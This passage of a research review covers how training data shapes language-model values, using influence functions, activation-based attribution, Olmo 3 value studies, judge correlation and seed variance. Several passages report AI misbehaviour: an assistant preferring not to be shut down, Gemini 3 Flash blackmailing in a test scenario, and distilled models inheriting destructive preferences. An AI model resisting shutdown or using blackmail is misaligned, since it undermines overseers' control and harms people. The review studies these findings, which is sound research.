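The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 7 billion parameters it has 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's matrix from two much smaller ones. They also had to compute a separate gradient for every candidate passage, so they searched only a fraction of the pretraining text.

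In one case that resembles a question about values, an assistant was asked to consent to being shut down and replied that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was science fiction in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay.

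These results don't show that the assistant learned its wish from such stories. The assistant was a tuned model, but Grosse and colleagues computed influences only for pretrained models, so they could not compare the influence of the stories with that of the tuning data. Earlier work had also found that influence functions poorly predict the results of actually retraining a model. They better approximate how a model would change if it were adjusted to fit the training example z a little better while staying near its current parameters and outputs. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against this local change and left open how well it captures real training.

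### A cheaper score from activations

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) replaces gradients with the model's internal activations. Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied a fault in OLMo 2 7B. The SFT checkpoint refused certain harmful requests, but after DPO the model complied with them if they came with a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". The method has three steps:

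1. The researchers took 150 such prompts and ran both answers, the refusal and the compliant one, through the SFT checkpoint. They averaged the activations over each answer and subtracted the refusal's average from the other. The mean of these differences is a direction that stands for the new behaviour.
2. For every pair in the DPO dataset, they subtracted the rejected answer's average activation from the preferred answer's.
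3. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between the two differences, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite ways.

The highest-ranked pairs were mostly requests for crude or explicit content in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, show how such scores relate to influence functions. They let f be the model's activation along a direction v that represents a concept, such as "evil". They then ignore the curvature H, ignore how a parameter change has different effects on different texts, and replace the remaining gradient with a difference in activations:

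score(z) = v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]

Here a is the average activation. An example scores highly if its answer lies further along v than the answer the model would have given anyway. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for the influence function. Leaving out the model's own answer reduced the time to 57 seconds. Using a direction also reduces a known weakness of influence functions, which often favour training examples only because they share words with the test question. The simplifications are drastic, though, and the derivation doesn't guarantee a correct ranking for a particular model.

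### How the values of Olmo 3 changed

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026) applied this approach to a broad value profile. They chose Olmo 3 7B Instruct because its developers have published the data and checkpoints for every training stage. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a longer account of the work, describes the evaluation.

The test consists of 43,960 user requests, each of which implicitly sets two values against each other, drawn from a list of 265 such as "playfulness & humor" and "mental health sensitivity". For each request, Claude Opus 4 had written 14 reference answers, seven per value, ranging from strongly opposed (0) to strongly in favour (6). A grader placed Olmo's answer on both scales, and the value with the higher position won. The researchers then used these results to fit a Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use for raters' choices,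 and obtained one score per value. The scores rank the values against one another, so a value can fall only relative to others.

The study measured the ranking of values in a model at five checkpoints: the base model, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on reasoning examples, after SFT on instructions, after direct preference optimization (DPO) and after reinforcement learning. The ranking changed most during instruction SFT and DPO, less during reasoning SFT, and least during reinforcement learning. Safety-related values ranked low in the base model. SFT raised values such as "trauma responsiveness" and "age & developmental appropriateness", and DPO lowered them again in favour of values such as "luxury" and "sexual freedom & pleasure".

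The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning changed little because it rewarded only answers that can be checked automatically. This explanation may be incomplete, since the developers of Olmo 3 also used Qwen3 32B to score open-ended chat answers in some of their reinforcement learning.

Another Goodfire team found the same reversal with different tests. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Olmo models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on Dolci, the preference data behind Olmo 3. After DPO, the models refused fewer requests, both harmful and harmless. The developers may not have intended this. In many of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the preferred answer is simply the one from a large model and the rejected answer is the one from a small model. If the small model refused more often, DPO would have taught Olmo to refuse less.

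### The refusal confound

Refusals also complicate the evaluation. For some values, such as "intellectual property rights", the reference answers that express the value most strongly are consistently refusals. The researchers gave each value a refusal score, the share of its top-rated reference answers that decline the request, and compared these scores with the value rankings of 12 leading models. Values with high refusal scores tended to rank high in Claude models and low in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. A difference between two companies' models on dozens of values may therefore largely reflect how often each model refuses requests.

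To reduce this problem, the researchers built a second version of the evaluation using requests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not refuse and reference answers that contain no refusals. Changes in the new rankings still correlated with the original refusal scores, though less strongly. Values connected with caution seem to change together even when the model has nothing to refuse.

### Predicting value changes from the data

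The researchers then tried to predict how DPO would change the ranking without training a model. They used the reference answers to find a direction for each value in the activations of the SFT checkpoint. For each preference pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's activation from the preferred answer's and computed the dot product of the difference with each value's direction. Their prediction for each value was the average of its dot products over the dataset.

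Sun and colleagues compared the averages for different values instead of interpreting each one by itself, because a value's direction may contain a generic component that almost any dataset would match. They checked whether the values with the highest averages also rose most, and report a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.741 between predicted and actual changes during DPO.

The forecast of 265 values may be less detailed than it looks. To the researchers' surprise, most of the change during DPO came from Olmo becoming less likely to refuse, and they think their method was probably detecting just that. If refusals become rarer and values with high refusal scores all fall together, one correct guess about refusals puts much of the ranking in the right order. The method did get the direction of the change from the data, which the refusal scores alone cannot provide, and in some cases it predicted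 more than those scores could explain.

Bhalla and colleagues made a similar prediction for features of Olmo's preference data, such as topics, formatting and refusal phrases. Their prediction explained 90% of the variation in how much features changed across the whole dataset, but only 58% for particular kinds of prompt, many of which made up only about 0.1% of the data.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* also reports cases where prediction failed, such as DPO on HH-Harmless, a set of human preferences about harmless answers. The preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted a safer model, but Olmo became less safe. Even the preferred answers were far less safe than Olmo's own answers would have been. DPO compares the two answers in a pair and doesn't take into account whether the model could already give a better one. The effect of an example therefore depends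 on the starting model as well as on the example's label.

Prediction also failed for the two SFT stages of Olmo 3. The method compares each training answer with the model's own answer, which may mean little if training starts from a base model or overwrites much of what the model does. For SFT in general, a separate text-embedding model, which represents what a text is about, often predicted changes better than activations. But the embedding model could not predict that training on buggy code would lower some safety-related values, because it represented the data only as ordinary programming questions. Activations gave a moderate correlation in that case. None of the methods predicted how large a change would be.

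### Why the opposing examples lost

The same researchers object to explaining values by their most influential training examples. After DPO, Olmo began validating the beliefs of a user with symptoms of psychosis. The researchers used Goodfire's method to score every preference pair for its influence on this behaviour. In the highest-scoring pair, the preferred answer complied with a request and the rejected one refused, while in the lowest-scoring pair the preferred answer was the refusal. The highest-scoring pair seems to explain the change, but any behaviour has some most influential example, and finding it does not explain why the examples that pushed against the behaviour failed to prevent it.

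Suppose 1,100 pairs affect a model's stance on immigration. If 600 of them each raise the log-odds of a supportive answer by 0.01 and the other 500 each lower them by 0.01, the log-odds rise by 1 overall. The top-ranked pair's effect is only a hundredth of that, and a pair in the other group cancels it. The stance shifts because the first group outweighs the second, which a list of top examples doesn't show. Averaging the scores over the whole dataset, as the researchers did for their forecasts, reflects the difference better.

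Their training experiments support this. SFT on only the safer half of WildChat made Olmo safer than SFT on all of it, despite using fewer examples, so the other half had been limiting the change. The model's starting point also matters. When they trained on 16,000 of Olmo's DPO pairs, values changed more with the labels reversed than with the original labels, even though the answers were the same in both runs. The SFT checkpoint was already cautious, and it was easier to make it more cautious than less.

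### When filtering fails to remove a trait

An informal 2026 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that removing the handful of SFT examples suspected of teaching a model a trait often does surprisingly little to remove the trait. The post follows up the team's comparison of SFT-only and production models, which had suggested that most of Gemini's safety properties come from pretraining and SFT.

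The team studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash after SFT. The model expressed negative emotion when repeatedly told it was wrong, expressed doubt that the year was 2026, and used blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Olmo 3 showed none of these to the same degree after its own SFT. The researchers then ran new SFT on the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash with 10,000 prompts from Olmo's data, varying only the source of the answers. One set was Olmo's original answers, and the others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

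The date confusion and the blackmail persisted in models trained on Gemini's answers but largely disappeared in those trained on Olmo's original answers. Models trained on Kimi's or GLM's answers also moved towards the level of the model that had written them. Negative emotion, however, hardly depended on which model wrote the answers, and fell when the prompts changed from Gemini's to Olmo's.

The team had listed seven possible reasons why filtering fails, and these results bear on each:

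| Possible reason | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The remaining answers contain mild forms of the trait that the filter misses | Still possible for date confusion and blackmail |
| Answers from a related model pass on the trait through unrelated content | Unlikely, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash started from different initial weights |
| Pretraining text describes what Gemini is like, and SFT tells the model that it is Gemini | Unlikely in its simple form, since the three traits did not change together |
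| The model infers from all the SFT answers what kind of assistant wrote them, and that kind has the trait | Mild support, since date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers |
| The SFT prompts do not cover the situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Possible for negative emotion; does not explain the other two, which changed with the answers alone |
| Certain prompts distort what the model learns, whoever answers them | As in the row above |
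| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the SFT data | Contradicted for date confusion and blackmail, which Olmo's answers removed |

The second row refers to the hidden transfer shown in experiments with animal preferences. Those experiments used copies of one model. Two Gemini models with different initial weights may still have more in common than that difference suggests, so the evidence against hidden transfer is indirect. The blackmail result also calls for some caution, because Olmo rarely identified the opportunity for blackmail, and lack of ability may explain why it avoided it.

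The team then looked for the prompts responsible. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 led to an answer that mentioned a date. The model had the date confusion when it was trained on Gemini's answers to these prompts and Olmo's answers to the rest, but not when the two sources were swapped. The 540 prompts that led to role-play had the same effect on blackmail. But when the team dropped these prompts and kept Gemini's answers to all the others, both traits stayed almost as strong.

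The post describes these sets of prompts as both sufficient and necessary. Calling them necessary goes too far, since the model acquired the traits without training on Gemini's answers to them. The swap shows that contrary answers can suppress a trait, not that the original answers were needed. As in the case discussed earlier, either of two sources would have been enough, but here both are parts of one dataset.

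### Traits without a small set of responsible examples

Such redundancy may be common. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which it gave harmful answers to 45% of unrelated test questions. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered the rate only to 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%, so the scores were informative. Training on only 5% of the examples produced rates from about 20% to 60%, depending on which ones the researchers selected. But a random 5% was enough to produce roughly the whole effect, so removing one fifth still leaves plenty of examples to teach the same behaviour.

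This would mean that a model's opinion on immigration came from thousands of examples that each lean slightly one way. Deleting the most partisan ones would leave most of the model's lean in place, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the opinion came from somewhere else. An older study of smaller networks, *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), likewise found no small subset of examples critical for learning a concept.

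A model can also acquire a trait from examples that are not about that trait. Google DeepMind's researchers think that Gemini Flash learned a general readiness to play roles, and that this produced the blackmail. Training on Gemini's answers to only 89 safety-related prompts, with Olmo's answers to the rest, raised the blackmail rate. A filter that searches for blackmail or political opinions would miss such examples. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), after a keyword filter had removed destructive commands, an AI auditor read 1,200 training examples and found only one more to remove. Models trained on the rest still acquired their teacher's preference for destructive actions.

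The trait may also have come from earlier training. Bhalla and colleagues removed DPO pairs that encouraged questionable fan fiction, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write it. They then found a much larger group of such examples in Olmo's SFT data. General sycophancy was also high before DPO, and changing the DPO signal hardly affected it. In such cases, an attribution method that scores only the DPO data will still rank some examples highest, and those examples will look like the cause.

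### Removing examples and retraining

Retraining without the suspected examples directly tests whether they caused the behavior. When Goodfire removed the 30,000 highest-ranked of OLMo 2's 378,000 DPO pairs and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint, compliance with the harmful requests fell by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels of top-ranked pairs reduced it by 78%. Twenty AI models had written the answers in the dataset, and removing the data from the four worst reduced compliance by 84%. This last test comes closest to identifying a source as this report uses the term, but it involved removing a different amount of data, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

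Deleting training examples and rewriting them test different things. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence functions to select 2.5% of the SFT examples for four models, looking for those that affect whether a model admits that a question has no known answer. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers had strong effects in both directions, and stronger ones than rewriting random examples. This result is useful to a developer who wants to change a model, but it is weaker evidence about where the original behaviour came from, because the rewritten answers teach the model something that the original data did not.

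As in a swap experiment, a researcher needs several runs. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that attribution should predict a distribution of outcomes because training is partly random. In the audit of 1,200 examples, removing the single flagged example raised the rate of destructive actions from 8.8% to 27.8% in one of three training runs. That run alone would suggest the example was extremely influential, but the audit paper treats the jump as a sign of how much results vary by chance. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for every filter they tested.

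Researchers can also test a tracing method by planting a bias in the training data and checking whether the method finds it. *f-INE* (2025) adds 50 examples with slanted answers about a subject such as Joe Biden to a clean instruction dataset, which makes the tuned model more negative about him. The test shows whether a method can find a bias concentrated in a few known examples, but the same method may still miss one spread across half the dataset.

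Ranking preference pairs is cheaper than testing the rankings. For the full OLMo 2 preference dataset, Goodfire's method took about 12 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI, and cost about $30. A gradient-based method cost about $320, and having GPT-5-mini rate the answers cost $500. Each test of a ranking then requires another round of DPO. Testing all 378,000 pairs one at a time, with 12 runs each, would take about 4.5 million rounds. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) notes that Goodfire's work relied on published preference pairs and intermediate checkpoints. Most commercial developers don't release these, so outsiders can't do the same ranking or testing for their models.

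Most researchers lack the resources to repeat pretraining even once. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a substitute. Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty sampled 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining data and estimated their influence on several tests. Literature had an unusually large influence on a test of social reasoning. They then trained Olmo to "unlearn" the most influential literary documents, and its score on that test fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. They measured an ability rather than a value, and a model that has unlearned a text may differ from one that was never trained on it. The same procedure could be used to measure changes in a model's value profile, with a small fraction of the compute needed to repeat pretraining.

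## Why the sources stay entangled in practice

Pretraining text, example answers, human raters and AI judges have usually influenced each other before an experiment begins, although the methods described so far treat them as separate sources that a researcher can change one at a time. A judge may have been trained on the same web pages as the model it judges. Those pages may contain answers from older chatbots, and human raters often choose between answers that another company's model wrote. Even where researchers can keep the sources apart, two training runs on the same data can produce different values. The developers of the leading closed models also don't release what researchers would need for a comparison.

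### Judges and models that learned from similar text

Suppose a judge favours immigration, and a model trained on its ratings does too. Both may have picked up the view from similar web text, even though the judge looks like the source. *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) offers a theory of AI feedback in which the judge's values and the model's always have such a common origin. Young tries to explain how a model can become safer by training on its own judgments, even though those judgments contain no facts it did not already have. Young's latent value hypothesis is that pretraining stores human values in the model, but the model makes little use of them when it writes. On this account, an instruction in the constitution to pick the less harmful answer brings these values out, and training on the resulting choices connects them to the model's writing.

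Young expresses this as a linear model. Let h be the vector of numbers that represents an answer inside the model. The starting model favours answers that lie far along a direction w:

log P_start(y | x) = h · w + constant

When the same model acts as a judge and reads constitution c, it favours answers along another direction, v_c:

P(judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(h₁ − h₂) · v_c))

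This is the Bradley–Terry formula with h · v_c as the reward. Putting that reward into the KL-penalised formula gives:

log P_tuned(y | x) = h · (w + v_c / β) + constant

Feedback therefore turns the model's writing direction towards the judge's direction, and a smaller β turns it further.

In Young's two-dimensional example, safe answers lie along (1, 0), the model writes along (0.1, 0.995) and the judge chooses along (0.95, 0.31). With β = 1, feedback raises the cosine similarity between the model's direction and safety from 0.10 to 0.63, and between the model and the judge from 0.40 to 0.84. Agreement with a judge is therefore weak evidence of transfer, because the two already agreed to some extent before any feedback, and a researcher who saw only the finished model would credit the judge with all the agreement.

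The theory also predicts that swapping one judge for another will make little difference to the trained model if both judges learned from similar text and are given the same constitution, because their v_c should be nearly the same. But changing the constitution can matter a great deal. In the same example, a harmful constitution with the direction (−0.8, 0.6) leaves the model at −0.40 on safety instead of 0.63. Young's claim that no external information enters the system seems to overlook the constitution, which determines the outcome even though the theory traces the values themselves to pretraining.

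Young also makes two testable predictions. Larger judges should give better feedback, because they represent values more accurately, and AI feedback should fail for norms that emerged after the pretraining text was collected. The paper contains no new experiments, but it is consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding that base models contain directions for moral concerns. Its main weakness is that it assumes what it most needs to explain. In the theory, the model judges better than it writes because Young assumes that the constitution points almost exactly at the true values. Young also shows that the theory fails for values where the best amount lies in the middle, as is probably true of political balance, because no single direction then leads to improvement everywhere.

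There is more direct evidence that judges resemble each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges pick the better of two answers and counted an error whenever a judge disagreed with the dataset's reference label. They used five open models with two prompts each, which makes ten judges. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, then n judges provide about as much information as this number of independent ones:

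n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The correlation among the ten judges was 0.21, so together they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, the correlation was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

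Shared pretraining text is a plausible cause of the correlation between the judges' errors, but the experiment does not identify a cause. Preference optimisation alone does not seem to explain the correlation, because training three of the open models as judges with GRPO slightly lowered it. Some of the shared errors may also be mistakes in the reference labels. If three perfect judges were scored against a dataset with 8% wrong labels, they would all appear to fail on the same items, and their errors would correlate perfectly. The experiment tested how the judges rated answer quality, so their political leanings could be more or less similar than these errors.

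Researchers can remove this confound by planting a view in one judge and the opposite view in a copy of it, as Kim and Choi did with views about animals. Both judges have the same pretraining data, which therefore cannot explain a difference between the models they train. This experiment measures the effect of a planted view, but not how much of a judge's natural view was already present in the model. Measuring that would require a judge whose pretraining data overlaps little with the model's, perhaps a historical model like talkie.

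### Chatbot answers in the base model

A base model can show what pretraining contributed before any human rater or AI judge was involved, but only if its training text excludes the answers of earlier chatbots, because raters and judges helped shape those answers.

In December 2023, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, declined a request on the grounds that it violated OpenAI's policy. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, said that the web is full of ChatGPT's answers and that xAI had accidentally collected some with its web data. If he is right, a habit that OpenAI had trained into its own model reached a competitor's model through ordinary web pages. It is hard to tell how much of a recent web crawl consists of such text, because AI-text detectors make mistakes and rarely identify which model wrote a page.

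Developers also deliberately add assistant-style data, often during midtraining. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) pretrained models with up to 1 billion parameters on web text and varied what they added in this phase. Including the instruction dataset Flan as 5% of the mix made almost no difference. After SFT on LIMA, a small set of example conversations, the largest model's loss was 3.316 with or without Flan.

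That result measures how well a model predicts text, and a change of opinion may affect only a few words in an answer, so a little instruction data could still make the base model a worse baseline. Flan also consists mainly of language-processing tasks, which express few opinions. In Olmo 3, by contrast, Huang and Cai saw sycophancy jump when training began to include instruction data. A developer could therefore see no change in loss while the base model starts to behave like an assistant.

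Some of what looks like an assistant's character may come from human text. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) extracts a direction that represents the assistant's usual persona from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then adds it to the activations of their base models. The base models began to describe themselves like helpful people in human roles, and they mentioned spiritual or religious purposes much less often. The paper concludes that tuning mostly built on helpful human characters already present in the base models. Both base models date from 2024, so chatbot text in their training data could have contributed to these associations. But if it were the main source, the models would probably have described themselves more often as AI systems than they did.

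This also affects the evidence for the latent value hypothesis. Young cites the discovery in base models of a direction for refusing harmful requests to argue that pretraining on human text is enough to produce one. In a recent base model, that direction could come partly from thousands of ChatGPT refusals that users posted online.

The simplest way to keep chatbot text out of pretraining is to use a base model whose text predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Pythia qualifies because its developers used a text collection from 2020. When Fulay and colleagues built reward models from Pythia, most of them leaned left, so such a lean can appear even when the base model has seen no chatbot text. However, we cannot use a model trained on old text to measure how much chatbot answers add to a newer model. Comparing a crawl from 2020 with one from 2026 would not isolate that effect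 either, because people's opinions and the topics they discuss have also changed. A better experiment would be to pretrain two models on the same recent crawl, with suspected AI text removed for one of them. Any chatbot answers that the filter missed would make the measured effect smaller.

### Answers that other models wrote

AI models usually write the answers that people rate. In HH-RLHF, people compared answers from Anthropic's own models. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated answers from a pool of 17 models, including several versions of Llama and GPT-4 itself. WildChat, which many developers use for supervised fine-tuning, records conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Datasets described as "human feedback" or "real user conversations" therefore also contain text written by models.

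The authors of the answers can give a dataset a political lean even if its raters have no political preferences. Suppose that every pair contains one answer from model X, which supports immigration in 60% of its answers, and one from model Y, which does so in 30%. X writes more clearly, so the raters choose its answer 80% of the time whatever its stance. In 42% of the pairs, only X's answer is supportive, and in 12%, only Y's is. Among these pairs, the raters choose the supportive answer this often:

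(0.42 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.2) / (0.42 + 0.12) = 0.67

A reward model trained on this data could learn that people prefer supportive answers by two to one, when they only preferred clear writing. The mistake can't be found from the labels alone, but a researcher who recorded which model wrote each answer could detect it by looking at choices between two answers from the same model.

Changing the raters does not solve this problem, because all the raters may see answers that lean the same way. In the small PRISM experiment from *Subliminal Preference Transfer in LLMs*, even the models trained on Chilean and Mexican ratings remained closer to American and British opinions. The shared starting model could explain this, as could the answers participants had to choose from.

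SFT examples can pass on a political lean even if they have no political content. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, smaller models picked up a slight lean from the answers that partisan versions of Llama gave to puzzles, knowledge questions and school mathematics. Part of the explanation may be a habit of choosing particular numbers, which the opinion data had apparently taught the Llama versions and which the smaller models could imitate. Each puzzle had two numbered options, and option 1 was correct in 51% of cases, but the Llama versions chose it in 13% to 95% of cases, depending on their earlier training. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the lean also passed through knowledge questions with lettered options and through mathematics answers in free text. The paper does not establish how that happened.

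To separate the influence of whoever writes the answers from that of whoever rates them, a researcher could have two models answer the same prompts, have two groups of people rate both sets of answers, and train a model on each of the four combinations. Using answers from the model in training would keep other companies' models out of the data, but the raters could then only reward positions that this model already takes. People could write all the answers instead, but this is expensive and gives the writers the influence that the models had. The answers will reflect the values of whichever people or models write them, so a study can at most measure that influence.

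### Differences between runs of the same recipe

If a researcher trains two models, each under a different judge, and finds a difference of five percentage points, chance may explain the whole difference. Changing only the random seed can change a model's values, because the seed determines the order of the training data, the starting values of any added parameters and, in reinforcement learning, which answers the model writes.

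*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* measured the variation between training runs by repeating its training with three seeds. The standard deviation between runs in a model's agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.012, for OLMo 2 after SFT and DPO, to 0.076, for OLMo 2 after SFT, GRPO and DPO. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 after the same training, depending on the seed.

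These numbers allow a rough calculation of how many runs a swap experiment needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about:

runs per judge = 15.7 × (standard deviation between runs / size of effect)²

| Standard deviation between runs | Effect of 0.10 | Effect of 0.05 | Effect of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.040 | 3 | 11 | 63 |
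| 0.076 | 10 | 37 | 227 |

The formula gives fewer than two runs in the first two cells, but a researcher needs at least two to see any variation. It also slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is small. With a standard deviation of 0.04 and one run per judge, two equally effective judges would produce a gap of at least 0.05 in 38% of experiments.

Researchers can reduce the number of runs they need by pairing runs that share a seed and prompts, as Kim and Choi did. If paired results have a correlation of 0.75, about 10 pairs can replace the 37 runs in the table. Testing more questions does not replace additional runs, because it only measures the same two models more precisely. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language skills rather than values, the variation between training runs was about twice the error bar researchers usually report.

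The noise also depends on what one measures. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) uses a model's internal activations to measure how fine-tuning shifts its bias towards social groups. Over three seeds, the measure had a standard deviation of only 0.003, compared with an average shift of 0.291 on one dataset. Such a measure would need far fewer runs, but a stable shift inside a model doesn't guarantee equally stable answers.

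Averaging over a few seeds helps only to a limited extent. Itzhak and colleagues trained three versions each of OLMo and T5 on the model's original instruction data and found that some cognitive biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. When they averaged the three versions and compared the result with the originally released model, the correlation across biases was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. They conclude that the patterns are largely preserved, but a correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. Part of the mismatch may come from their use of a training method that takes less compute, rather than from chance.

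A comparison between Llama and Gemma uses one pretraining run of each, however often the researcher repeats the tuning, so some of the difference could come from chance variation in pretraining rather than from the text. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten pretraining runs for each of five model sizes and reports highly consistent training overall, with a few outliers. But its largest models have 410 million parameters, and it examines language abilities and representations rather than values. Only a few companies could afford a second pretraining run of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

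### What outsiders can infer about closed models

In December 2023, users also complained that Grok gave left-leaning answers, although Musk had advertised it as an alternative to chatbots he saw as left-wing. Musk publicly blamed Grok's pretraining data, the internet text it had learned from, and promised to move the model closer to neutral.

Outsiders had little evidence with which to test Musk's claim that Grok's left lean came from web text. The lean could have come from text people wrote on the web, from ChatGPT's answers on the same pages, from xAI's example answers and raters, or from the system prompt. Babuschkin's explanation of the OpenAI refusal made ChatGPT's answers a more credible source, at least for refusals. If they also influenced Grok's politics, Musk would have been right, but the lean could still have originated in OpenAI's tuning. In March 2024, xAI released the weights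 of Grok-1's base model, which is unusual for a commercial chatbot. Researchers could then survey the base model, but they did not have the tuning data or the checkpoints between the base model and the chatbot. Even if they had found a clear left lean in the base model, they could not have told whether it came from human or chatbot text.

Comparing versions of a model shows how much it has changed, but not what caused the change. In the first experiments with *PoliticsBench*, Grok 4.1 was the furthest right of the tested models and GPT-4.1 mini the furthest left. This suggests that xAI may have kept Musk's promise, although the complaints from 2023 did not use the same test, and the furthest-right model in a group is not necessarily right of centre. Between the two versions, xAI could have changed the pretraining text, the example answers, the feedback and the system prompt, and outsiders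 see only the combined effect. Their measurements also depend on graders from the same small group of companies. *PoliticsBench*, for example, used Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its graders.

The system prompt is the one source that outsiders can sometimes isolate. In July 2025, xAI told Grok in its system prompt not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then posted antisemitic messages on X, and xAI removed the instruction. Outsiders could see the change and its date because xAI published its prompts. Developers who access a model directly can also replace the visible system prompt with their own and ask the same questions again. If the answers still lean the same way, the original prompt is not the only cause. The test cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of tuning, however, and a company can add hidden instructions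 that users cannot remove.

For everything else, outsiders depend on what developers choose to say. OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries list kinds of training data without their shares, so readers can learn that a source was used but not how much it mattered. Developers' statements about causes need more caution, because a company has reasons to prefer some explanations. Blaming the internet, for example, draws attention away from the company's own choices of examples and raters. A reported experiment is better evidence than an opinion about the cause, even when outsiders can't check it. Google DeepMind, for example, compared Gemini with and without the later training stages, which no outsider could have done.

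Lambert and colleagues argue that organisations using RLHF have to specify the ethics they applied and answer questions about whose preferences they included. A developer could partly do this without releasing any weights, by publishing the model's value profile after each training stage, along with the questions and grader used to measure it. Outsiders could then see when a lean appeared. To find out which source produced it, the developer would have to train the model again with one source changed, or let somebody else do so.
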